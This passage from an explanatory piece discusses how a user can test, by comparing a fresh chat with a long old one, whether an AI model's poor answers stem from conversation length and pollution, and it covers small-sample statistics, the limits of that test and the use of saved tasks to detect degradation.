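If all four new answers are good and all four old ones are bad, luck is an unlikely explanation. If four good and four bad answers were divided at random between the two chats, four to each, a perfect split in either direction would occur once in 35 times on average. A result of three good answers in the new chat and one in the old proves very little. Most results will be unclear even when the difference is real. If the true success rates were 40% in the old chat and 80% in the new one, all four new answers would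 be good and all four old ones bad only about 5% of the time.

If both chats do well, the original bad answer probably came from bad luck or the earlier wording. If both do badly, the user can ask for the same thing in a more common form, such as Python instead of Erlang. If that works, it suggests that the task was unfamiliar, or just harder, in its original form.

Agreement among the answers doesn't show that they are right, so they need to be checked against something outside the conversation. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% in Şenol's long conversations, its repeated answers to the same question became slightly more alike in wording.

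The short test can't separate pollution from length, because the new chat removes both. Pasting a long, harmless document into another new chat before the request gives a rough idea of the length effect, though a document isn't the same as an assistant's old replies. The test also can't detect whether the service has got worse since last week, because both chats run today. A user would need a set of saved tasks with known answers to detect that, and about 20 would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 50% correct, but not a much smaller fall. If the new chat does clearly better, that result applies only to one task and one old conversation, which the user picked because it had already gone wrong.
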